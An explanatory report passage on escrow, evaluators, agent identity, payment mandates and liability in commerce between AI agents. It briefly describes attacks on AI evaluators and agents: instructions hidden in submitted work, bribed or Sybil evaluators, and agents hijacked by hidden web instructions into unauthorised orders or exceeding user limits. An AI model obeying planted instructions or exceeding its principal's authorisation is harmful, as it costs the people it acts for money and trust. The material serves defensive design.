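Sealed reports, which the contract opens at the same moment, don't prevent extortion. They work in auctions because bidders want to hide their bids, but an extortionist wants the victim to know what he will report. The seller could lock 1,000 dollars in another contract that returns the money only if his sealed report reads "delivered", and then show that contract to the buyer.

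Goharshady extended this trick to prove that every strictly two-party escrow for physical goods lets the seller extort a buyer who cares only about money. The seller sets up two extra contracts. The first returns a large deposit to the seller only if the seller acts in a copy of the escrow as though it had delivered the goods. The second pays the buyer an even larger deposit if the seller acts differently in the real escrow than in the copy. The buyer can then be sure the seller won't back down. The same reasoning should apply to custom work that no program can check.

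A firm could defeat the threat by programming its buying agent to report the truth even when that loses money. A seller who knew this would lose 100 dollars by trying extortion, but the firm loses 200 dollars whenever it meets a seller who doesn't believe it. Honest parties could also disagree about whether the two J. Smiths are one customer, and the contract would then destroy 300 dollars over a 100-dollar job.

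Deposits work better for a digital product that already exists. USC Viterbi's *Death of the Middleman?* (2019) describes a scheme by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari in which the contract stores the fingerprint of a product, such as an e-book, before the sale. In a dispute, the contract compares fingerprints, and whoever lied loses their deposit. A firm that orders a cleaned list can't use this scheme, because nobody knows the fingerprint of a file that doesn't exist yet.

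### Calling a judge only when there is a dispute

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) describes an escrow contract that uses an arbiter only for disputes. The buyer puts the price x in escrow. If the goods don't arrive, the buyer bets an amount λ that the arbiter will agree. The seller can either give up, and the buyer gets everything back, or bet λ as well. If the seller bets, the winner gets the price and its own bet, and the loser's bet pays the arbiter.

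Suppose the arbiter is wrong with probability γ. A seller who delivered nothing would win x with probability γ and otherwise lose λ, so the bet must be large enough to make contesting a true complaint unprofitable. An honest seller wins x with probability 1 − γ, so the bet must also be small enough to make contesting a false complaint worthwhile. Together these conditions give

xγ/(1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ)/γ.

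For a 100-dollar job and an arbiter who errs 10% of the time, any bet between about 11 and 900 dollars works. At a 40% error rate, the range shrinks to 67–150 dollars, and at 50% no bet works. This makes subtle faults a problem, because an arbiter who almost never notices a wrong merge has an error rate near 100% on files that contain one, even if it does well on others.

The arbiter's pay also depends on the size of the bet. For a 32-cent payment with a 10% error rate, the bet can't exceed $2.88, which might be enough to pay for a language model to judge the work but hardly enough for a person to do it.

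*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI agents. The seller deposits a stake before starting, and the contract treats the work as good unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. Disputes that a program can't settle go to a panel of human experts or AI agents. A lack of response therefore favours the seller, whereas in ERC-8183 it favours the buyer.

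### Ways of judging compared

| Who judges | Cost | Speed | Bribery and collusion | Whether extra identities help an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | 3 to 21 times the network fee of a simple approval in the fingerprint jobs | Immediate | Nobody to bribe, but sellers can write work that passes a poor test | No |
| Named evaluator | One evaluator's fee | Any time before the deadline | High, especially if the evaluator has no bond | Yes, if buyers pick from an open list |
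| AI evaluator | One or more model calls | Seconds | A seller can bribe the operator or hide instructions in the work | Yes, if one operator runs several "independent" evaluators |
| Staked jurors | Fees for several jurors | Usually days, longer with appeals | An attacker must buy votes or a large share of the stake | No, if selection depends on stake |
| Claim stands unless challenged | Very little without a dispute | The full challenge period, even for good work | A seller can pay the challenger to stay quiet | Depends on who judges the disputes |

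*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes several ways a seller can corrupt the evaluation, including secret bribes, evaluators that the seller controls, and evaluator pools filled with false identities. An attacker might also insert its own evaluator by getting a transaction onto the blockchain before the one that assigns the evaluator. ERC-8183 fixes the evaluator when the buyer creates the job, so this last attack works only on systems that assign the evaluator in a separate step.

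An evaluator without a bond has only its future business to lose. If it expects to earn 20 dollars from later jobs, a bribe of slightly more than 20 dollars could persuade it to approve a 10,000-dollar payment, and a new evaluator might accept almost nothing.

In Sun and colleagues' version of the bond rule for evaluators, each bond must exceed g/(tq), where g is the gain from cheating, t is the number of false approvals needed, and q is the chance that an evaluator loses its bond for a false approval. If an 80-dollar theft needs two false approvals, and each has a 50% chance of being penalized, each evaluator needs a bond of more than 80 dollars for that job alone. A proposal in the *ERC-8183* thread would require a minimum stake and a waiting period for new evaluators, and would assign them at random so that the buyer can't choose its own judge.

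But a penalty requires proof that the approval was wrong. Sun and colleagues point out that approvals of good and bad work can leave identical records on the blockchain, so somebody else has to examine the file and decide whether the approval was right.

Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, avoids this by comparing jurors with each other. It draws them at random in proportion to the tokens they have staked, and those who vote against the majority lose some of their stake to those who vote with it. Splitting a stake among a hundred names doesn't increase the chance of selection, so the draw is Sybil-proof in that sense. An attacker with 30% of the stake still has a 22% chance of holding a majority on a panel of three and a 10% chance on a panel of nine. The scheme also rewards jurors for predicting how the others will vote. If most jurors would glance at a tidy file and approve it, a juror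 who finds the wrong merge loses money by voting against them.

### How well AI evaluators judge

Sun and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. They counted a human rating of 3 or more as acceptable, which made 48 answers acceptable and 72 unacceptable. Here are the results for four related models, from the smallest to the largest:

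| Model | Unacceptable answers approved (of 72) | Acceptable answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

If the judge in an escrow wrongly approves an answer, the buyer pays for bad work, and if it wrongly refuses one, the seller goes unpaid. The larger models in the table protected buyers better but left more honest sellers unpaid. The human ratings are only a rough standard, because an answer rated 2 falls just short of acceptable and a real contract would state its own requirements.

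Even the format of a verdict affected who got the money. When the escrow program accepted only a bare score, it treated longer replies as if no verdict had been given and refunded the buyer at the deadline. Interpreting the same replies more tolerantly changed 91 of these refunds into 67 payments and 24 rejections, but 40 of the payments were for unacceptable answers.

Adding more models didn't reliably help. The researchers paired Qwen3.5 9B with Google's Gemma 4 E4B and required both to approve. Gemma didn't reject any of the 19 unacceptable answers that Qwen had approved, and the pair stopped two of them only because Gemma gave no usable verdict. Adding a third model and switching to majority voting doubled the number of unacceptable answers approved, from 17 to 34. Committees drawn from eight small models and deciding by majority vote typically approved 44 or 45 of the 72 unacceptable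 answers, whether they had one member or seven. Five of the eight models approved more than half of these answers on their own, so weak members explain part of this result, and stronger models might do better.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a committee can improve reliability. If the errors of n evaluators have a correlation of ρ, the committee's average vote is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.5, seven evaluators are as reliable as 1.75 independent ones, and a committee of any size is no more reliable than two.

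A company that sells AI verification reported a more encouraging test in the *ERC-8183* thread. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and 40 of 50 borderline ones. But the company wrote the borderline cases itself, and all three models could agree and still be wrong.

The same caution applies to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), which covers disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Holders of a digital token vote on these disputes through a system called UMA. Language models that could look up public information closely matched the voters' final rulings. The models might do the voters' job faster, but the match doesn't show that the voters were right. These bets also concern public events, which models can look up in news reports, but they can't look up there whether two J. Smiths are the same person.

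An AI evaluator has to read what the seller submits, so the seller can put instructions to the evaluator in the file. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted instructions changed a shopping agent's rankings, but they tested evaluators on ordinary answers. The error rates in the table therefore apply to sellers who aren't trying to fool the evaluator.

### What a refund can't repair

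Escrow can't help with faults that the buyer finds after the contract has released the money, just as a bond can't help once the seller has withdrawn it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a fault found after the challenge period lowers the seller's reputation score but costs it no money. The firm could hold back part of the price for longer, say 20 of the 100 dollars for three months. That would give the cleaner a reason to fix faults found late, but an honest cleaner would have to wait three months for all of its profit.

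A refund also can't make leaked data secret again. The cleaner needs the firm's whole customer list to do the job, and it still has that list even if the evaluator rejects its work. Every evaluator or juror who inspects the file gets a copy too, so a more thorough judgment can increase the risk of a leak.

The customers have no say in the escrow. If one J. Smith starts receiving another J. Smith's invoices, the firm and the cleaner may both have been satisfied when the contract released the payment. Any compensation for the customers has to come from outside the escrow.

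### Jobs for which escrow is enough

Escrow works best when a program can check the result before the deadline and the buyer can't lose much more than the price. Baxi's proposed market allows only work with acceptance rules that a machine can check, and excludes open-ended creative work, exploratory research and strategy without a defined goal. Converting a file to another format or calculating a fingerprint would qualify.

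A program can also check part of the cleaning job, by confirming that every address follows the agreed format and that no customer has disappeared without a recorded merge. To test the merges, the firm could hide in the list 50 pairs of records that it already knows should or shouldn't be merged. If the cleaner gets 5% of pairs wrong, there is a 92% chance that it will get at least one hidden pair wrong, provided it can't tell which pairs they are.

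The seller should also have a chance to correct small mistakes. When Sun and colleagues had eight models calculate fingerprints, all 64 calculations were right, but 9 of the answers weren't in the required format. ERC-8183 has no way to send work back for correction, so a seller whose calculation was right but whose format was wrong would receive nothing.

Escrow is probably not worth using for most x402 payments. An ERC-8183 job takes five steps on the blockchain, and any outside evaluator will want a fee. The operator with 20,000 agents records its smallest jobs as credit outside the blockchain and settles only the more valuable ones on it.

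## Tying an agent to someone who can be held responsible

Bonds and escrow can repay a victim only from money set aside in advance. To claim more, the firm has to know who is behind the cleaning agent.

An agent can offer three kinds of evidence about who is responsible for it. A *persistent key* is a secret number the agent uses to sign its messages, so that anyone can check whether two messages came from the same keyholder. A *verified principal* is a person or company whose identity someone has checked and linked to the agent. A *proof of authorisation* is the principal's signed permission for a particular act.

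An agent can have a lasting key, an identifiable owner or a signed authorisation without having the other two. The cleaning agent could sign five hundred files with one key while its owner stays anonymous, so customers would have a record of its work but nobody to sue. A registered company may publicly accept responsibility for the agent but use a new key for every job, so customers can't connect its jobs. A plain x402 payment from a new wallet contains a signed authorisation for 100 dollars, which proves only that whoever controls the wallet agreed to pay.

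Knowing who the principal is also doesn't prove that they authorised what the agent did. If a hidden instruction on a web page tricks the firm's purchasing agent into ordering ten cleaned lists, the seller can easily find the firm, but the firm asked for only one list.

### IDs for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the instance's past incidents and links to any instances it created.

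A counterparty needs to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, forged it in someone else's name, or attached a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and signatures protect against alteration and forgery. To prevent an attacker from using another agent's genuine ID, the system must also tie the ID to each message the agent sends. These measures don't ensure that the information in the ID is true, so the counterparty still has to trust whoever wrote it.

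An instance ID does little against whitewashing unless it leads to the user, since opening a new chat creates a new ID. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. A user could break this trail by copying the instructions into a new conversation by hand or by running a model privately. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people.

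*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a later paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), distinguishes an agent's ID from *identity binding*, which means checking someone's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which a registry can connect to a person.

### One delegation from signature to cancellation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add the proof of authorisation. They build on OpenID Connect, the standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. For the firm's purchasing agent, it would work like this:

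1. The firm's purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed ID token, a small file that identifies the manager.
2. The manager registers the purchasing agent with the provider and gets a second token that describes the agent.
3. The manager signs a delegation token, which contains digital fingerprints of the other two. It says that the agent may spend up to 100 dollars on list cleaning until Friday, and it gives an address where anyone can check whether the manager has cancelled it.
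4. The purchasing agent shows the tokens to the cleaning agent. The cleaner's software checks the signatures, the fingerprints, the limits, the date and the cancellation address.
5. On Wednesday the manager discovers that someone has hijacked the agent, and cancels the token. Any seller who checks after that refuses the order.

Cancelling the token doesn't undo orders that sellers have already accepted. If a seller's software checks for cancellations only once an hour and the agent places ten 100-dollar orders an hour, then unless the token limits total spending, the hijacker could spend another 1,000 dollars. Tokens that expire within minutes would reduce this loss, but the manager would have to approve new ones constantly, and people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

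South and colleagues advise setting limits that ordinary software can enforce, such as which accounts an agent may use or how much it may spend. A language model can translate the manager's plain English into such rules for the manager to review, but it shouldn't enforce the English directly, because it could misread it or be tricked. The token can therefore prove that the manager allowed a 100-dollar purchase, but not that the agent chose a competent cleaner.

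So far, only the seller has learned who it is dealing with. The firm needs the same evidence from the cleaning agent because the firm pays first.

### When the agent brings in another agent

The purchasing agent may pass some of its authority to a helper that compares offers. The helper's limits should be no wider than the agent's. But if the agent has a 100-dollar limit and gives three helpers the same limit, each helper's token looks valid and the firm could spend 300 dollars. Somebody has to keep a running total of the spending, just as a trust network has to stop several payments from using the same capacity.

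South and colleagues suggest that an agent asked to do a task by another agent should restate its limits precisely before it starts. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it will read only the amounts and vendor names in the 2025 transactions, and the user or the project-management agent approves and records these limits.

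A seller at the end of the chain also has to verify every step back to the manager. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of existing standards, found no production-ready standard that makes this possible. OAuth, the usual standard for granting access, is designed for a person approving one program's access to one service. If developers use it unchanged for agents, an agent either reuses the user's token, which makes the two indistinguishable in the records, or gets a key that allows far too much.

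Some proposals aim to fix this. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) describes an extension that validates chains of delegation. *AAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft, adds a way to spread cancellations between organisations within a fixed time.

Subcontracting is different because the hired agent acts for its own principal, not for the firm. If the cleaning agent pays a stranger's agent to merge the duplicates, the firm's chain of permissions would not identify that agent's principal, so the cleaning agent would need to keep its own record of whom it hired for which part of the work.

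### Payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an addition to A2A. It works with cards and is also meant to work with x402. Its central idea is the *mandate*, a signed permission to buy. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the user agreed to buy, and a Payment Mandate gives the payment companies the amount, the payee and the account to pay from.

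A user who is present signs the final order. A user who will be away signs *open* mandates that contain conditions, and the agent later signs *closed* mandates for a specific order and presents both kinds. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user lets the agent spend up to 200 dollars on one pair of gold sneakers from one shop within an hour, and the agent buys them for 199.

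AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. An ordinary program without a language model has to show the user the terms and collect the signature. The open mandate names the agent's key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. An agent could still try to spend the same open mandate twice, so the designers tell developers to have ordinary software control the signing. Payment companies may also reject overlapping orders.

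In a dispute, the mandates and signed receipts show what the user approved, what the merchant offered and whether the payment went through. An earlier version of AP2 included examples of how these records could help. If an agent picked blue shoes instead of red and the user signed the final order anyway, the signature counts against the user. If the agent exceeded the user's conditions on its own, comparing the two mandates shows that it did. Each payment network still decides who bears the loss.

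For the cleaning job, the mandates could prove that the firm ordered a cleaned list for 100 dollars, but not whether the two J. Smiths are the same person. They might help more with the agent that booked flights for the wrong weekend, if the user's conditions included the dates. AP2's standard conditions cover the shop, the items and payment details such as amount, date, method and frequency, but not travel dates. Those would need a new type of condition, and a seller whose software doesn't recognise it must refuse the order.

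The strength of a mandate also depends on who vouches for the user's signature. An outside issuer, such as the user's bank, can give the user a credential for signing. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can obtain the user's consent and sign the mandate with its own key. If the user later denies having agreed, the second kind of mandate is evidence only that the company said the user agreed, and the user may be blaming that same company.

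AP2 is still at an early stage. Its sample programs use simulated payment providers, and the current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. The identity company Dock reports in *Truvera enables AP2 mandate issuance* that the alliance will develop AP2 alongside Mastercard's similar framework, Verifiable Intent. Dock advises developers not to treat version 0.2 as finished.

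### "Know your agent" checks

Banks have to verify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and payment companies now use the phrase "know your agent" for similar checks on software. Visa announced its version, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes it as a way for merchants to distinguish Visa-approved agents from malicious bots.

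According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, each approved agent gets its own key and signs its requests to a shop. The request shows that the agent wants to look up or buy a product, and whether its user already has an account there. The shop checks the signature against Visa's registry. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the signature also contains the time and a session number, so a thief can't resend an old request.

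Visa says the signature also lets the merchant verify that the user gave permission. But the key belongs to the agent, so a hijacked agent could make the same signature. A mandate signed by the user would be stronger evidence of what the user wanted.

| System | What it can prove in a dispute | What it leaves open | Who decides which parties to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' delegation token (a proposal) | The account holder signed these limits for this agent | Whether anyone has checked the account holder's legal identity | The identity provider, and each service that accepts its tokens |
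| AP2 with a user credential | The user's credential approved the order or its conditions | Whether the goods or work were any good | Credential issuers, and the merchants and payment companies that accept them |
| AP2 with a trusted agent provider | The provider stated that the user approved | Whether the user really did | Each merchant or payment company, through its own list of providers |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent sent this request at this time | Whether the user wanted this purchase | Visa |

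Approval can also go out of date if an operator later replaces the agent's software. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and its blockchain identity so that a counterparty can verify all three. They measured how much computing the checks require, but not whether the checks reduce fraud.

These payment systems mainly help a shop recognise a buyer's agent. An ordinary shopper has less need to check the shop, because a payment company has already vetted it. The firm that hires an unknown cleaner has no such assurance, so a registry of shopping agents wouldn't solve its problem.

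### One principal behind many agents

A registry of principals would make it useless to create many false identities. In an earlier example, a hundred participants who each gave every newcomer a one-dollar credit line could lose 100,000 dollars to an attacker with 1,000 identities. If they each gave one dollar to every verified principal instead, they could lose only 100 dollars to that attacker. A bad record would also follow the principal to its next agent, so whitewashing would require a new person or company instead of a new name. Douceur's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies only where no central authority certifies identities.

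A limit of one identity per principal works only if someone can recognise the same principal across all issuers. If five issuers check applicants separately and never compare their records, one principal can obtain five identities.

An owner can also set up more companies. If a shell company costs 300 dollars and a verified newcomer can steal 1,000 dollars before anyone notices, each new company earns the owner a profit of 700 dollars. Issuers could register the people who control the companies too, but an owner could then pay other people to lend their names.

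Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. This would deter a cleaner who depends on that reputation, but somebody who never plans to run an agent might rent out an identity for 50 dollars. A stolen credential is worse, since the evidence then points to an innocent person, who may not have the money or expertise to challenge it. Chan and colleagues therefore say an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation.

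An agent's ERC-8004 identity also keeps its history when its owner sells it, so a buyer could use a good record to commit one large theft. A market could prevent this by attaching the record to the principal. The agent's new owner would then start without one. But if someone bought the company registered as the principal, the record would stay with the company even though different people now ran it.

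### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeepers

An identity provider that confirms every delegation can see which services a person's agents use. South and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the provider a single point of surveillance. Shops could also track an agent's ID much as advertisers track cookies. Chan and colleagues add in a 2025 paper that losing anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowing.

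One way to protect privacy is to reveal less to each party. Under AP2, the merchant gets the order details and the payment companies get the payment details, and a shared fingerprint lets an adjudicator join the two in a dispute. An identity provider could also give each counterparty a different pseudonym for the same user. But then 1,000 firms that each paid the same operator 100 dollars in advance couldn't tell that they were all exposed to one principal. A pseudonym that stays the same within one market and changes between markets would avoid this problem, like the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed.

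An agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal for such *personhood credentials*. If each person could get only one, a market could use them to limit false identities. But if an agent ruined a firm's customer list, the firm would know only that someone was responsible, and would have nobody to claim compensation from. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it under agreed conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. For a 100-dollar complaint, this procedure would have to cost much less than a court order.

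*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to identify an agent's owner only when there is a reason to. An authority plants distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that runs the agent searches for that content to find the customer's account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests on real agents whose owners weren't trying to hide. For owners who are, the method uses canaries based on meaning, which survive rewording and can't be removed without making the agent worse at its task. The method works only if a company runs the agent, so it wouldn't identify someone who runs a model on a private computer.

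If services start to require IDs, people who run their own agents might be locked out or forced to use a large provider, because no AI company issues IDs for those agents. The 2024 paper suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Such a service could cheaply certify a key, but it would not verify who the principal is. The paper also recommends that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on use, and require IDs only where the stakes are high. Most x402 payments are far too small to justify an identity check, and an anonymous seller of larger jobs could post a bond instead.

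Whoever runs a registry gains power over who can trade. If shops blocked every agent that Visa hadn't approved, Visa could decide whether an agent's developer had a business. A registry can also be too lax. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and often skipped the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* proposes that people sign mandates for their agents directly, without a central registry or a trusted third party. But a signature from an unknown person proves only that someone holds a key, so a firm that wants to know who signed still needs somebody to verify the signer's identity. If several issuers competed to do this, each would have less power. But they would have to compare their applicants to stop one principal from registering with all of them, and those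 comparisons would create another record of who runs which agents.

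## Who pays when the deposit runs out: liability and insurance

Knowing who the principal is doesn't help much if the principal can't pay. Suppose one cleaning job in 1,000 leaks the firm's customer list, and a leak costs the firm and its customers 100,000 dollars. The company behind the cleaning agent has deposited a 1,000-dollar bond and owns nothing else. After a leak, the victims can take the bond but are still 99,000 dollars short.

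A party with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes is *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this can lead the party to take too little care to prevent accidents. For example, a company that can lose only 1,000 dollars treats a 100,000-dollar liability as a 1,000-dollar one.

Say a 5-dollar security check would cut the risk of a leak from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

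| | Expected harm per job | Expected loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | $100 | $1.00 |
| With the check | $10 | $0.10 |
| Saving from the check | $90 | $0.90 |

The check costs 5 dollars and prevents 90 dollars of expected harm, but it saves the company only 90 cents, so the company skips it. The company would need to have about 5,600 dollars at stake before the check paid for itself.

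The company may also take jobs whose expected harm exceeds their value. If the clean list is worth 150 dollars to the firm and costs 80 to produce, the job creates 70 dollars of value, which is less than the 100 dollars of expected harm from unchecked work. A firm that knew this could insist on the check, but its customers can't because they aren't part of the deal.

The company's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under *strict liability*, it owes compensation for any leak it causes, while under *negligence* it owes compensation only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives judgment-proof parties a stronger reason to be careful, because taking care frees them from liability altogether. If the check only halved the risk of a leak, the company would need 10,000 dollars at stake to have a reason to run it under strict liability, but 5,000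 under negligence.

### Wallets and thinly funded companies

Giving the agent its own wallet doesn't create anyone new to sue. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), citing a law firm's analysis, reports that US law still holds a person or a legal entity responsible. If the principal is a person, victims can pursue that person's other property as well as the wallet, but if it is a limited company, they can normally reach only what the company owns.

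Company owners relied on limited liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't make the owner personally liable to an injured pedestrian. An operator of AI agents could likewise spread twenty agents over ten companies and withdraw the profits every month. Courts sometimes hold owners liable, especially those who mix the company's money with their own, but proving such a case costs far more than most agent transactions are worth.

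A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that victims would otherwise bear. For the cleaning company, that share is 99%.

### What the law already settles

Two agents can make a binding contract in the United States. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, the contract is binding even if no person reviewed the agents' actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also allows such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

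The Uniform Act lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct it. It has no matching rule for a principal whose own agent makes the mistake. That principal has to rely on general contract law, which may not help much. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs swapped cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had broken its contract. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program.

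The firm could therefore sue the cleaning company for breach of contract over a bad list, subject to any limit on damages in the terms. A customer who never dealt with the company would have to sue for negligence. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and by that test it is careless to skip a 5-dollar check that prevents 90 dollars of expected harm. But in most states a stranger can't recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence, so a J. Smith who pays someone else's invoice may have no claim.

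Agency law, which makes employers answer for their employees, fits AI agents less neatly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool, not a legal agent. The principal is still responsible for how it uses the tool.

Payment law mostly protects consumers. The US Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers out of a bank account, but it doesn't cover business accounts. A transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave account access to the person who made it. It is unclear whether this exception applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Credit card rules also let consumers dispute charges for goods that weren't delivered as agreed.

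The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. However, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes, so the firm couldn't use it to claim for a ruined customer list.

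A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so these claims still fall under each country's law.

### What courts have decided so far

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A California statute, AB 316, now rules out a similar defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), they can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

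A US court has also let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers using it. That theory could make a vendor directly liable, but the court hasn't found that Workday discriminated. Florida and California have both accused OpenAI of failing to make its systems safe enough, but these are only accusations.

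No court has settled how to divide a loss among several principals when their agents hire one another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that no established doctrine covers failures of autonomous agents, although legal scholars have proposed using product liability or making developers give up unjustly earned profits. Shopping agents raise a similar problem because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

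### Proposals for who should pay

The proposals differ most in what happens when the principal has no money.

| Proposal | Who pays for the 100,000-dollar leak | If the principal has only 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the principal | The principal | Victims lose 99,000 dollars |
| Liability shared with the developer | The principal and the model's developer | The developer pays the rest, if each is liable for the whole loss |
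| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer still pays |
| Minimum capital | The principal | The principal can't trade |
| Registration | Whoever is liable under other rules | Victims know whom to sue, but still lose 99,000 dollars |
| Legal personhood | The agent, from its own assets | The agent's own assets decide what victims get |

Strict liability for the principal spares victims from proving what went wrong inside a complicated system and puts the loss on the party that chose the software and can test it. The main worry is that principals can't manage the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls strict liability an open legal question and warns that it would discourage people from using agents at all if they couldn't insure against it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) prefers to let people insure themselves against harm from AI, as they do against medical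 expenses. That would compensate the customers after a leak, but it would give the cleaning company no reason to run the check. Liability insurance for the company would give it a reason if the premium depended on the check.

Sharing liability with the developer brings in a party that usually has more money and can fix a fault for every user at once. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't see every tool, password and instruction that operators give their agents. If the developer had to pay for every leak, it would raise prices for everyone, and careful operators would subsidise careless ones. Supporters can reply that the developer should pay only for faults it could have found or fixed.

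Wagman gives a precedent from the card industry, where the party that hadn't adopted chip technology had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could put the loss on an operator that ignored a security update, or on a developer that never issued one. Vendors and operators can also divide the losses by contract, but their agreement doesn't bind consumers or regulators.

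Compulsory insurance directly addresses the problem of judgment-proof companies, which don't have enough assets to pay the damages they owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums make such a company pay in advance for losses it could never cover afterwards, and that the law has to require the insurance because the company wouldn't choose to buy it. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental liability that judgment-proof companies behave differently from other companies, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves outcomes.

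Insurance can also make people less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. With 100,000 dollars of cover, ignoring the insurer's own costs, the cleaning company should pay a premium of 10 dollars a job if it runs the check and 100 if it doesn't. If the insurer can observe whether the company runs the check, spending 5 dollars on it saves the company 90 dollars in premium. If the insurer can't, the company pays the same premium either way and skips the check. The insurer then has to charge 100 dollars a job, five times the company's profit.

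A minimum capital requirement doesn't depend on an insurer's knowledge, so it can work better when precautions are hard to observe, but it also excludes careful people with little money. Shavell proved that the best requirement is lower than the full possible harm, because a stricter one shuts out people whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. In the example, about $5,600 would be enough to make the check worthwhile, although it would leave most of the damage from a leak unpaid.

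If agents had to be registered to trade, much as cars must be registered to be driven, payment companies would refuse any agent without a registered principal. Registration makes a principal easier to find, but it doesn't ensure the principal can pay, and people who run agents abroad or in private may ignore it. A government could address the risk that the principal can't pay by requiring proof of insurance with every registration, as many do for cars.

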